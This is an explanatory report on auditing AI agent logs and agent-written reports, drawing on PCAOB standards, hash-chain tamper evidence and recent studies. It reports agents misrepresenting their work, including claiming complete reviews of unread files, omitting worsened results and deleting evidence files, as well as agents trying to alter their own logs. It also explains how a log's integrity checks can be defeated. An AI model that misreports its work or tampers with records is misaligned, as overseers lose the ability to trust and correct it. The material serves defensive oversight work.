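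The privacy objection is stronger for some records than others. A copy of all model traffic could include every customer file the agent read, and the data could leak from that copy too. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the outside record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and on how long the operator keeps it. For policy P-7, those fields would include the sender, recipient, time and attachment fingerprint, but not the text of the email.

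Figuera's receipts contain fingerprints instead of the inputs and outputs, so the examiner also needs the original inputs from somewhere else, as with Sharif's log format. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, and if the owner loses the decryption key, nobody can read past receipts. Anyone can still see in the public log which service signed a receipt, and anyone who holds the agent's access token can find all of that agent's receipts.

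The most serious objection is that some actions, such as an agent editing a file on its own computer, leave no trace with any second party. *Agent Authenticator* labels such actions "runtime-reported" because the agent's own harness is the only source. A kernel monitor can record them reliably, but only while the kernel is trustworthy. Cui and colleagues assume that it is, and that the agent has not gained control of it.

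Receipts have the same limit. An agent that calls no services generates none, so an owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or was working somewhere that issues no receipts. The log's operator might also return only 10 of 20 receipts, and each of the 10 would pass every check. Figuera suggests that an owner who needs all the receipts could download the whole log or have services submit each receipt to several independent logs.

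Operators can reduce unseen actions by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent has no credentials of its own and the only route to the bank is through the payment gateway, bypassing the gateway becomes much harder. Operators can't do the same for an agent that reads a confidential file and uses what it learned in an otherwise normal email. An email gateway would record the email, and a file monitor might record that the agent read the file, but neither would show that the file influenced the email.

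## Testing the logging system instead of its entries

Some of an agent's actions, such as an edit to a file on its own computer, leave no outside record to compare with the log. For these actions, the examiner can use the second option in paragraph .10 of AS 1105, which is to test the controls over the log's accuracy and completeness.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing a company's internal control, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. Suppose the wholesaler relies on an alarm meant to sound whenever the harness fails to save an entry. If the alarm sounds only when the disk is full, and the harness is built to discard malformed requests, the alarm's design is deficient because it would miss those requests even when working as designed. If the alarm covers every kind of loss but an engineer muted it in June, only its operation is deficient.

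An auditor who wants to rely on a control when auditing the accounts needs evidence that it worked for the whole period of reliance. The standard also ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they usually give, from least to most: asking staff, watching the control operate, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again. An engineer's assurance that nobody can edit the log is therefore weaker evidence than the list of accounts with permission to edit it, and the list is weaker evidence than an attempted edit that fails.

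### Access, change and operation

The general controls that auditors test in ordinary computer systems have close equivalents for an agent log.

| Area | Control | Test | Failure that defeats reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access by the agent | The agent's credentials cannot change or delete entries | In a test copy, use those credentials to try to change a planted entry | The agent and the log writer share an account |
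| Access by staff | Nobody who runs the agent can change or delete entries | Inspect every account with those rights, including administrators' accounts | The engineer responsible for the agent also administers the log store |
| Model and harness versions | A second person tests and approves each change, and each entry names the versions | List the versions that appear in the log and find the approval for each | An untested version ran for three weeks |
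| Logging settings | Changes to what the harness logs need the same approval | Compare the live settings with the approved copy and read the history of changes | Somebody switched off logging for one tool in August |
| Dropped events | The agent stops if the harness cannot save an entry | Disconnect the log store in a test copy during a payment | The agent keeps paying and the harness discards the entries |
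| Clocks | All the systems take the time from one source | Compare the times of the same payments in the harness's log and the gateway's | The clocks differ by more than the gap between an approval and a payment |
| Retention | The store keeps entries until the audit is over | Retrieve entries from the oldest month | The store deletes entries after 90 days |

Whether an agent has write access to its own logs matters because agents have tried to change them. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that agents had tried and failed to do so in its internal tests.

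One common control is storage that prevents entries from being changed or deleted for a set time. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends such storage for logs that serve as compliance evidence. AWS sells this storage, but the reason it gives is sound, since nobody can rely on an audit trail that somebody could have altered. The storage protects an entry only once it arrives. If the harness collects entries on the agent's computer and sends them every ten minutes, an entry can be unprotected for up to ten minutes.

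In their GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues prevented the harness from writing to the outside ledger or bypassing it. The two programs that wrote the ledger had separate database accounts, and the only way out of each run's network was through the proxy that logged the model traffic. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The operator could still have rewritten the ledger.

When testing changes, the examiner should start from the versions in the log, because an unapproved change will not be in the file of approvals. This can still miss a change of model. If the wholesaler's harness requests the model by a general name, and the provider later assigns that name to a newer model, the log may contain the same name all year. To establish that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues would check the model's name and the identifiers for the tool descriptions,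 the approval step and the rules on what the agent may execute against the versions in force.

A wrong clock can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose the agent pays a supplier at 10:01:30 and a manager approves the payment at 10:02:30. If the approval server's clock is 90 seconds slow, it records the approval at 10:01:00, so the late approval appears to have come before the payment.

The danger with retention is that somebody puts the log in the wrong category. AWS suggests keeping operational logs for 30 to 90 days, debugging logs for 7 to 14 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If the wholesaler treats its agent log as an operational log, most of the year's entries will be gone before the annual audit. Reading the retention setting isn't enough, because a seven-year setting introduced in November does not restore the entries from March.

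### Running known actions through the agent

The most direct test of a logging system is to have the agent perform actions the examiner already knows about, then look for them in the log. Each action should appear once, with the right details, and the log should contain nothing else.

For the invoice agent, the examiner could use a test copy with invented suppliers and a test payment gateway that keeps its own list. The examiner writes down the expected entries before the run. Every payment should have a different amount, so that a duplicate or a swapped recipient is easy to recognise. The list should also include the awkward cases in which logs tend to lose entries. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

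| Known action | Entries expected | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary payments | 40 | 40, one with the wrong account number |
| 5 payments above the agent's limit, which the gateway refuses | 5 | 5 |
| 2 payment requests in one model reply | 2 | 0 |
| 1 payment that times out and succeeds on the second attempt | 2 | 1 |
| 1 payment that the gateway accepts just before the harness crashes | 1 | 0 |

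The log contains 46 of the 50 expected entries, or 92%, but all four missing entries come from unusual cases, which are rare but important when something has gone wrong. An examiner who tested only ordinary payments would have found the wrong account number but concluded that the log was complete. Examiners should therefore report the results separately for each kind of action rather than as a single average.

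This test is harder than it would be with ordinary software because the examiner cannot be sure that the model will request exactly the listed actions. The examiner can replace the model with a short script that sends fixed replies. This tests the harness precisely, but only with the kinds of reply that the examiner thought of. SWE-agent lost tool calls because real models sent replies that it didn't accept, and a script of well-formed requests would have missed the fault. It is better to run the test with both the script and the real model. With the real model, the test gateway's list shows which payment requests reached it, and the proxy's copy of the model traffic shows the requests that didn't.

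The examiner should also check that the test can detect missing entries by switching off logging for one tool in the test copy. If the comparison still shows a perfect log, the comparison is broken.

This resembles an audit walkthrough, in which the auditor follows a transaction from its origin through the company's systems into its financial records. The PCAOB specifies that the auditor should use the same documents and technology as the company's staff, which is an argument for keeping the test copy as close as possible to the live agent. Zhao and colleagues' proposed experiment also plants known events, but it would measure whether examiners reach the right verdict, not test the logging system.

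### What a pass covers

A pass is evidence only about the combination of model, harness and settings tested, under the conditions of the test. A test with ten invoices won't show whether the harness drops entries when it handles hundreds of invoices at once, or whether it loses text when a long conversation has to be summarised. Random faults are also easy to miss. A logging system that randomly drops one entry in 100 would pass a test of 40 payments about two times in three.

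In paragraph .16 of AS 1105, the PCAOB also cautions that watching a process gives evidence only about the moment of watching, and that people may work differently when watched. A warehouse clerk, for example, may count the stock more carefully in front of an auditor. A harness doesn't react to being watched, but a model's requests depend on the text it receives, so invoices from "Test Supplier 1" may lead it to send different requests than it would on a working day. The team that runs the agent may also take more care with the settings during a test week.

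The examiner can reduce this problem by planting a few known actions in the live system. With the managers' permission, the examiner could arrange small transfers between the wholesaler's own accounts without telling the team that runs the agent. Similarly, under AS 2201, auditors should vary their control tests from year to year to make the testing unpredictable.

Auditors can use a method called benchmarking, in which they test an automated control once to set a baseline. In later years, they can conclude that the control still works without repeating the test if they verify that it has not changed. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditors must keep testing them.

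The logging code in a harness may be a good candidate because it is a defined piece of software, and a fingerprint of its files can show whether anyone has changed it. But AS 2201 warns that an automated control may also depend on related files and settings, as an interest calculation depends on a table of rates. For a harness, the equivalent is the file that lists which tools to log.

The model is a worse candidate for benchmarking. The standard suggests benchmarking purchased software that the vendor doesn't let the company modify, because such software is unlikely to change. A company that rents a model over the internet can't modify it either, but the provider can. The standard also tells auditors to consider whether a control rests on an assumption that is no longer true, such as a control designed for positive amounts that stops working when negative ones appear. SWE-agent's rule of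 one tool call per reply has the same weakness. With the harness unchanged, the rule caused few missing calls with one model and many with another.

If the logging system changes during the year, the periods before and after each change need separate evidence. Suppose the wholesaler used version 4 of its harness until 30 April, version 5 until 30 September and version 6 after that, and the examiner tested version 6 in October. That test does not support relying on the March log. If the earlier controls matter to the auditor's assessment, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test those too. The examiner can test version 4 only if the wholesaler kept it and the provider still offers the same model. Otherwise the examiner needs an outside record for the months when version 4 was in use.

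The examiner also has to decide how many failures to accept. Under AS 2201, a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. That tolerance suits an opinion on a company's accounts, where small errors may not matter, but is much less suitable for a claim that a person approved every external email, because a single missing entry could be for an unapproved one.

### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

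A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, and the fingerprint of each new entry is calculated from its own content together with the previous fingerprint. In this example, the fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 to Adler | 0000 | 4c1e |
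| 2 | $1,200 to Brook | 4c1e | 9a07 |
| 3 | $300 to Castle | 9a07 | d35b |

If somebody changes the second payment to $1,500, recalculating the fingerprint of entry 2 gives e812, which doesn't match the recorded 9a07. If they also replace the recorded fingerprint, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still refers to 9a07. Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 referring to an entry that no longer exists.

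The culprit can get around this protection in two ways. The formula is public, so the culprit can recalculate the chain from the altered entry onwards, giving entry 3 a reference to e812 and a new fingerprint, f6a0. The resulting chain is consistent. The culprit can also delete entry 3, because no later entry refers to it.

The harness digitally signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Somebody without the secret key can recalculate the chain but can't produce valid signatures for the new entries. The operator usually has the secret key, however, and can rewrite the chain and sign it again.

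To guard against the operator, another party needs to hold a checkpoint, which consists of the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If that party has recorded "3 entries, d35b", it will notice a rewritten chain that ends in f6a0 or a chain with only two entries.

| What happens | Hash chain alone | With signatures | With an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes one amount | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
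| Somebody without the key recalculates the chain | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The operator recalculates and re-signs the chain | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Somebody deletes the last entry | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| The harness never writes an entry | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

The last column applies only to entries that existed when the other party recorded the checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, an operator could still rewrite up to an hour of the log unnoticed. A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, which addresses this problem by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it.

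### Events that nobody wrote down

Suppose the agent also paid $6,400 to a fourth supplier and the harness never logged the payment. The three entries still form a valid chain, their signatures are genuine, and the outside party's checkpoint correctly records three entries. Every check passes because each one tests only the entries that exist.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if the audited party could have left out a violation without changing any independent record, then signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints of its own entries cannot justify the verdict "supported". To test the common claim that a company's logs are "complete and tamper-proof", they therefore ask for a checkpoint held by another party and a separate comparison with a record that the agent does not write. They argue that even these checks would not establish "tamper-proof", because a successful check shows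 only that the entries match the checkpoint.

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real harness. The 28 aider logs that they had falsified for the reader tests also carried a hash chain, and the chain passed verification in all 28. It passed because the harness calculated the fingerprints after the content of the entries was set, so the chain could show only that nobody had changed the false record afterwards. A buyer who hears that a vendor's agent logs are "cryptographically verified" could easily assume that the entries are true.

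*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that seals agent events and publishes fingerprints of them on a blockchain. The paper lists completeness as a "non-goal". The system protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event does.

As a partial remedy, *HANSARD* (2026) proposes numbering events where they pass instead of where the harness saves them. Separate recorders would cover five channels: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to the agent's memory and task handoffs. Each recorder would number the events on its own channel, so an entry that disappeared later would leave a gap. The tool calls that SWE-agent rejected would have had numbers under this design, because the model had already sent them. The proposal still assumes that every channel the agent can use has a recorder, so the examiner would still need to test the agent's access.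 A known-action test could include an attempt to pay through each route that the agent's credentials allow.

### Halo-record

Developers can already install software of this kind, such as Halo-record, a free package by Brian Kuan that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a hash-chained file. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reported in August 2026 that anyone can check the file without a key, an account or the vendor's permission. This helps customers who want to know what a vendor's agent did with their data and would otherwise get only a written assurance.

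The *halo-record* page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, states that the operator can delete a bad day's records and seal the chain again, or never write a record at all, and the chain will still be consistent. To address this, the project uses a witness outside the operator's control, which periodically receives the number of records and the latest fingerprint but none of the contents. A witness that the vendor runs gives the customer no assurance, because the vendor could change both the log and the witness's file.

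The page overstates what the witness can show, however. It says that completeness requires a witness, and the command that compares a chain with its witness returns a "completeness verdict". A witness can reveal that the operator deleted records it had already counted, which covers the case of the bad day unless the operator deletes the records before the next count. It can't reveal that an action was never recorded. If the vendor's agent makes 500 tool calls and the recorder captures 480, the chain will still match its witness at 480 records.

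The package can also import entries from other logs, such as a gateway's, and marks each record with its source. An examiner should read those marks, because the chain seals an imported entry as it arrived, including any error from the earlier system. Halo-record stores only fingerprints and shortened summaries of what the agent sent to its tools, so the examiner may also need the original data, as with Sharif's format.

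Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package. He plans to fund the project by running a paid witness service, so he has a commercial interest in customers wanting one.

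## Outside information that reaches the examiner through the agent

A log can preserve every entry exactly as it arrived and still contain a false bank balance, if somebody changed the balance before the harness recorded it. Auditors face the same problem when a company forwards a bank statement. Outside evidence generally ranks above the company's own records, and the bank wrote the statement. But an employee downloaded it, the company stored it on its own computers, and somebody at the company sent it to the auditor. A person or a program could have altered a figure or left out a page at any of these steps.

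### What paragraph .10A requires

US standards had no specific rule for information of this kind until June 2024, when the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105. It did so because a company can modify electronic information it receives from outside before the auditor sees it. The paragraph covers bank statements, customers' orders, records of payments received and shipping data from carriers. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first audit affected at a calendar-year company is the one for 2026.

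The auditor has to do three things:

1. Understand the source. For a bank statement, this means finding out which bank issued it and how it reached the company.
2. Understand how the company received and kept the information, whether it processed it, and what changes it made before handing it over.
3. Test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect of any changes, or test the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it.

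An auditor can test directly for changes by comparing the information with either the version the company originally received or a version the auditor gets from the source, as the PCAOB suggests. For example, the auditor might compare the order data in the wholesaler's system with the customer's purchase order, or an interest rate in the system with the US Treasury's own figure. The information is still reliable if the system only rewrote a European date in the American format, but it may not be if the system dropped an order or changed an amount.

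Under paragraph .10, the auditor checks a company's own report for accuracy and completeness, whereas under paragraph .10A, the auditor looks for changes the company made to a document it received. If the bank made an error in the statement, an exact copy will contain the same error, and comparing the copy with what the company received won't reveal it.

It isn't always clear which of the two paragraphs applies. One commenter on the draft pointed out that a company may process outside information so much that it becomes the company's own. If the wholesaler combines its bank data with its customer list to calculate who pays late, the report is the wholesaler's work, and the auditor should test it under paragraph .10.

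### Objections to the draft, and a later concession

The 2023 draft would have required the auditor to test the company's controls, including its IT controls, or to "test the company's procedures". The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents auditors of US public companies, supported the aim but objected to this wording. It could not tell how testing procedures differed from testing controls, since the phrase "test the company's procedures" appeared nowhere else in the standards. It said the draft also seemed to make any auditor who chose to test controls test IT controls, even if a manual check by the company's staff was good enough.

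Its most serious objection was that the draft did not seem to let the auditor test the information itself, as paragraph .10 does for company reports. If the company's controls were weak, the auditor might have had no permitted way to show that a bank statement was genuine.

The PCAOB accepted these points. The final paragraph lets the auditor test the information directly and mentions IT controls only "where applicable". The board also removed a reference to the company's information systems, which had left commenters unsure whether the rule covered a PDF bank statement. It did not extend the paragraph to information that auditors get directly from outside sources, as one investor group had wanted, because it considered the existing rules on reliability clear enough.

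Three months before the rule took effect, the PCAOB made a further concession on testing in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). An auditor may not need a separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that somebody modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable. The auditor judges this from the risk of error in the account, the importance of the information to the planned work, and the results of other procedures. The wording of paragraph .10A did not change, but the board committed not to treat the lack of a separate test in such cases as a violation in its inspections and enforcement.

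This is a sensible way to avoid checking thousands of minor invoices, but the auditor still needs to understand the company's process, and much of that understanding may come from the company's own staff.

### An example with bank payments

The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (October 2025) includes a case in which the auditor compares a company's recorded revenue with its customers' payments. The company gets the payment data from its bank through a daily automated feed and converts them into a format that its accounting system can store. The risk of error is moderate, and nothing else in the auditor's work would show whether the stored data are reliable, so the auditor has to test them. The auditor can compare a selection of payments with the bank statements or test the controls over the feed.

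In sale 102, the customer owed and paid $1,200, but the wholesaler's list has $1,500. If somebody also changed the payment to $1,500 in the stored feed, the auditor will find no difference when comparing revenue with payments, but the bank statement will show $1,200.

But the statement also came through the company. In the staff's example, the auditor has already tested the bank statements while auditing the company's cash. Without that test, the auditor would only be comparing two copies that the company had kept, and a dishonest employee could have changed both.

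### Tool results as relayed information

A tool result in an agent log reaches the examiner in a similar way. When the invoice agent looks up an exchange rate on a bank's website, a tool extracts the text from the page, and the harness may shorten it before passing it to the model and writing it in the log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, argues that tool results need a record of their origin, since an agent may base its claims and later actions on them. It also recommends tracing whether each result was reliable.

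The examiner can start by asking who wrote the content. A web page usually comes from an outside publisher. If a database answer comes from the operator's own database, it is the operator's own information and needs the accuracy and completeness tests for company reports. The output of a software test, the text a program prints after checking whether some code works, comes from the computer where the agent is working, and the agent may be able to edit both the code and the test.

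The examiner then needs to know what the harness did to the content. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, marks incomplete entries so that a reader can identify them. Its recorder fingerprints files of up to 512 MB. For a larger file, it keeps the size and time stamp and marks the file as not fingerprinted. If the arguments of a tool call exceed 4 KB, it stores a shortened preview and marks the step. Without such marks, a shortened result can look identical to a short one, as with the file copies that cline shortened in its log.

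To find out whether the content changed on the way, the examiner has four options:

| Test | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the item again | Open the web page, repeat the database query or run the software test on a saved copy of the code | The page, data or software may have changed since |
| Ask the source | Ask the bank which exchange rate it published on 3 March | The source may keep no history or refuse to answer |
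| Compare fingerprints | Calculate the fingerprint of the bank's original file and compare it with the one in the log | The harness may have altered the file before calculating the fingerprint of its own copy |
| Check an independent trace | Compare the logged result with a separate program's record of what the tool returned | The separate program may not have recorded the content |

Matching fingerprints are strong evidence that the logged file is the original, provided the original's fingerprint came from the bank or another independent source. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because reformatting a date changes the fingerprint just as much as altering an amount. To judge the effect of the change, as paragraph .10A requires for a bank statement, the examiner needs both texts.

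*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an independent trace for agents whose tools run as separate servers. A small program in front of each server logs every request and response to a file that the agent can read but not change. After the session, a script compares the agent's own record with these files. In one deployment, the agent reported searching a cloud region in Montreal, but its request had named Ashburn. An error like this can pass every test for modification, because the server may have returned correct information about Ashburn and the harness may have copied it exactly. The examiner therefore has to check the agent's requests as well as the responses.

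The same system, however, logs each command and its arguments before the command runs, so the log shows that the agent started a test but not what the test printed.

### A failed test that the harness reported as a pass

Dai and colleagues compared agent logs with the model traffic. This comparison can't expose a false tool result that the harness both gave to the model and wrote in the log. They tested this case on mini-SWE-agent, one of their five coding harnesses, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model.

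In each of 14 runs, the agent had to repair a software fault. The researchers added code to the harness that replaced the output of the task's main test with a passing summary in the usual format whenever the test failed. It also changed the exit code, a number that a program gives to the operating system when it finishes. Zero normally means success, and any other number means failure. The false result then went to both the model and the log.

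In 11 of the 14 runs, the test failed and the harness changed the result to a pass. The test did not fail in the other three. The copied model traffic contained the false pass, so it agreed with the log. A copy kept by the model provider would have contained it too, because the provider only receives what the harness sends.

The researchers had a second source for the exit codes. A monitoring tool on the same computer recorded when each program finished and with which code, before the harness could change anything. They wrote two rules in advance for comparing this record with the log:

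- The exit code in the log must match the one the monitor recorded.
- If the log reports that a test passed, the program that ran the test must not have finished with a failure code.

The second rule is useful when an agent sends a test's output through another program, for example to keep only the last few lines. The command can then finish successfully even though the test failed.

The check caught all 11 altered runs and raised no alarm in 14 control runs with an unmodified harness. Samples this small are consistent with a true detection rate as low as about 76% and a false-alarm rate as high as about 19%.

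The false result did limited damage because Claude still repaired the fault in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, the code was still broken although the log showed a pass. When Claude read only the logs of these two runs, it correctly concluded that the fault remained. When it was also given the separate record of each run, it wrongly concluded that the fault was fixed in both. DeepSeek's model got both runs wrong with or without the extra record. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but extra evidence can mislead a reader if it contains the same false line.

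A recorder between the harness and the model captures what the harness passed on. To learn what the harness received, the examiner needs a recorder between the harness and the tool, where the monitor was in this experiment. Similarly, a record of what the wholesaler's accounting system sent to other departments would not show an auditor whether the system had already changed the bank feed.

The monitor also covers the last tool result of a run, which is missing from the model traffic. In the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, the comparison missed only one rewritten entry, a final test result that the researchers had changed from failed to passed. The monitor would have recorded the failure code.

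But an exit code is much less detailed than the output. If a harness changed "five tests failed" to "one test failed", the code would normally be the same. An exit code also would not reveal a change to the text of a web page or a database answer, because the program that fetched it would have finished successfully.

### Changed pages and mistaken sources

Fetching an item again works best when the source keeps dated versions. Suppose the agent recorded an exchange rate of 1.08 on 3 March, and the web page shows 1.11 when the examiner looks in January. The rate has probably moved, so the difference is almost no evidence about the log's accuracy. If the page is an old product manual and still matches the logged text word for word, that is good evidence that the harness recorded it correctly.

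*Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes linking each claim an agent makes to a specific passage, the version of the source and the steps the agent had taken by then. The examiner would then know that the agent relied on the March version. Someone must also have kept a copy of the page, not just its fingerprint.

A genuine source can also contain false information. Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and sends the wholesaler an invoice with new bank details. The mail system delivers it unchanged, the harness records it exactly, and the agent pays the thief. Fetching the email again returns the same invoice, its fingerprint is unchanged, and an independent trace matches the log. Replying to the email to check with the supplier also fails, because the thief will answer. The examiner would have to call the supplier on a number from an older contract.

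Testing whether information was modified does not show whether its source is reliable. Wirecard's trustee letters would have passed any test for modification, since EY received exactly what the trustee had sent. PCAOB staff addressed source reliability in their 2021 guidance on external sources.

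## Checking the report an agent writes about its own work

An agent writes its own closing report, whereas a bank statement that passes through the agent still comes from the bank. When the wholesaler's agent reports that it processed 212 invoices and held three for review, no part of that sentence comes from an outside party.

Although software produced it, the sentence is more like a finance manager telling the auditor that she approved all the March invoices than like a report from the company's system. A system report comes from a query, so the auditor can read the query, check the dates somebody entered and run it again on the same data. The agent's 212 did not come from a query. The model generated the number from whatever text the harness had kept in the conversation, and it might generate a different one if somebody asked again.

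The manager's answer, like the email from Wirecard's head of accounting, counts as inquiry, which the PCAOB does not accept as sufficient evidence by itself. Under paragraph .17 of AS 1105, inquiry includes formal letters as well as casual conversations, and the limit applies to conclusions about whether a control works as well as to assertions in the accounts. The auditor can use her answer to decide which approvals to look for, but still has to examine them.

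The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019) similarly cautions auditors that a signature on a review gives little or no evidence that the review was effective. The auditor also needs evidence of the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences. An agent's statement that "I reviewed all 212 invoices" is equivalent to a signature.

The comparison with a manager is imperfect in two ways. Paragraph .17 is about people, and a model has no job to lose if it misinforms an auditor. A manager may also have forgotten the events, while a model often still has the tool results in its conversation when it writes the report. An inaccurate report can therefore contradict text the model received minutes earlier.

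### From the report to the records and back

An examiner can check an agent report in four steps:

1. Split the report into claims that a record could contradict.
2. Write down what each claim covers, including the files, the version and the conditions.
3. Look for a log entry or outside record that would be different if the claim were false, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.
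4. Go through the log for important events and check whether the report mentions them.

The first three steps test the accuracy of the report and whether the events in it occurred. The last one tests its completeness.

Splitting the report into separate claims helps because different types of claim need different evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) sorted more than 20,000 claims by coding agents into three types. About 63% were about actions ("I ran the tests"), 32% about outcomes ("the bug is fixed") and 5% about things the agent had not done ("I did not change the settings"). An action should have its own log entry. An outcome needs evidence of the check that established it, and a claim not to have done something needs a record that would have shown the action.

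The second step guards against evidence that is genuine but concerns something else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sent off a software fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had succeeded, but on an older version without the fix.

Yang and colleagues also separate claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records. The second kind may still be true. If an agent runs no tests but reports that they pass, for example, the examiner should mark the claim as unsupported instead of false.

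In the fourth step, the examiner must decide beforehand which events are important, because no useful report lists everything. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. Failed tests, deleted files, messages sent outside the company, refused requests and edits to the tests themselves are reasonable choices. Only 0.3% of the 355,942 actions in that study matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents, so a search for them would give the examiner a short list to compare with the report.

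*AgentSWE* (2026) describes an omission of this kind in its benchmark, where coding agents build other agents. One builder, a DeepSeek model, left out of its report four results that had worsened in the version it delivered, although they were in its own development record.

### Four claims about one repair

Suppose the wholesaler asks a coding agent to fix the bug in its invoice program that replaced the original date whenever a clerk reissued an invoice. The program has 12 files and 48 tests. The agent reports when it finishes: "I read all 12 files. All tests pass. The bug is fixed. I changed nothing else."

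| Claim | What the log shows | What else the examiner needs | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read all 12 files" | Text from nine of the files | Nothing, if the log has every tool result | Contradicted |
| "All tests pass" | 48 tests passed at 14:10, and the agent edited a file at 14:16 | A rerun on the delivered version | True, since all 48 pass again |
| "The bug is fixed" | An edit to the code that saves the date | A rerun of the original fault | True for printed invoices, false for emailed ones |
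| "I changed nothing else" | No other edits, but one script | An outside record of file changes | Contradicted, because the script changed a settings file |

An examiner can use the log to check the claim "I read all 12 files" because reading a file leaves a tool result. The examiner should look for text from each file, since a list of file names shows only that the agent knew the files existed. If the log contains text from all 12, it shows that the model received that text, but not that it paid attention to it.

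The examiner should also count the files without using the agent's tool, to check that there are only 12. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a search tool returned 20 documents from 1920 but left out a note about its limits, which a clearer version of the tool included. The agent answered that those 20 were all of them. Models that checked the answer against the same tool output accepted it in most such cases, but reversed their verdict when they saw the clearer version. Similarly, if the wholesaler's file-listing tool stops at 12 names and the program has 15 files, an agent log can fully support "I read all 12 files" even though the review is incomplete.

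For "All tests pass", the log can show whether the agent ran the tests, whether it ran all of them and whether it edited anything afterwards. Sometimes this is enough to reject the claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the same sentence in a session where the agent had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests. In the example here, the agent ran the tests but then edited a file, so the log supports the claim only for an earlier version. The examiner can copy the delivered version and rerun the tests, and should use the original tests in case the agent changed them. The PCAOB calls this reperformance when auditors repeat a procedure that company staff carried out. A rerun also deals with the possibility, described earlier, that the harness altered the logged result.

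An agent that reports "The bug is fixed" is claiming more than "All tests pass", since the old tests evidently missed the fault. The examiner has to try to reproduce the fault by reissuing a June invoice in a test copy and checking the date, and has to test each way of reissuing an invoice separately. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt software plugin against a stand-in for the real service. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

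Even if the agent's claim "The bug is fixed" is true of the program, the accounts would still be wrong, because the repair doesn't restore the dates that the program has already overwritten. Invoice 2217 would still have its December date, and the wholesaler's allowance for bad debts would still be $100,000 too low.

"I changed nothing else" is the hardest claim to support. One log entry can refute it, but the lack of an entry is weak evidence if the agent could change files through a script. The wholesaler could fingerprint every file before and after the work, using an account the agent cannot reach, and compare the results. That would reveal the changed settings file.

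This kind of comparison misses anything the agent changed and then changed back. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studies what agents do when planted code replaces a normal software component. The planted code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 of the final reports (21%) mentioned the security problem, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. Some agents also deleted or overwrote the marker file that would have revealed it, so the final state of the folder was misleading too. The researchers could reconstruct what happened because they had an independent history of the file system. For changes on other companies' computers, the examiner would need those companies' records as well.

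### Reviews that claim more than the agent read

The best controlled evidence on false claims of reading comes from OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents five review tasks, each with 100 to 519 files that counted towards the score: a security audit, a check of a cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a review of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review and did not encourage cheating. All the files in a task fitted within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models.

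The researchers hid between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a disabled fraud alarm. They tested twelve models, eight proprietary ones in their makers' coding tools and four with downloadable weights in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
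|---|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but it had received text from only one.

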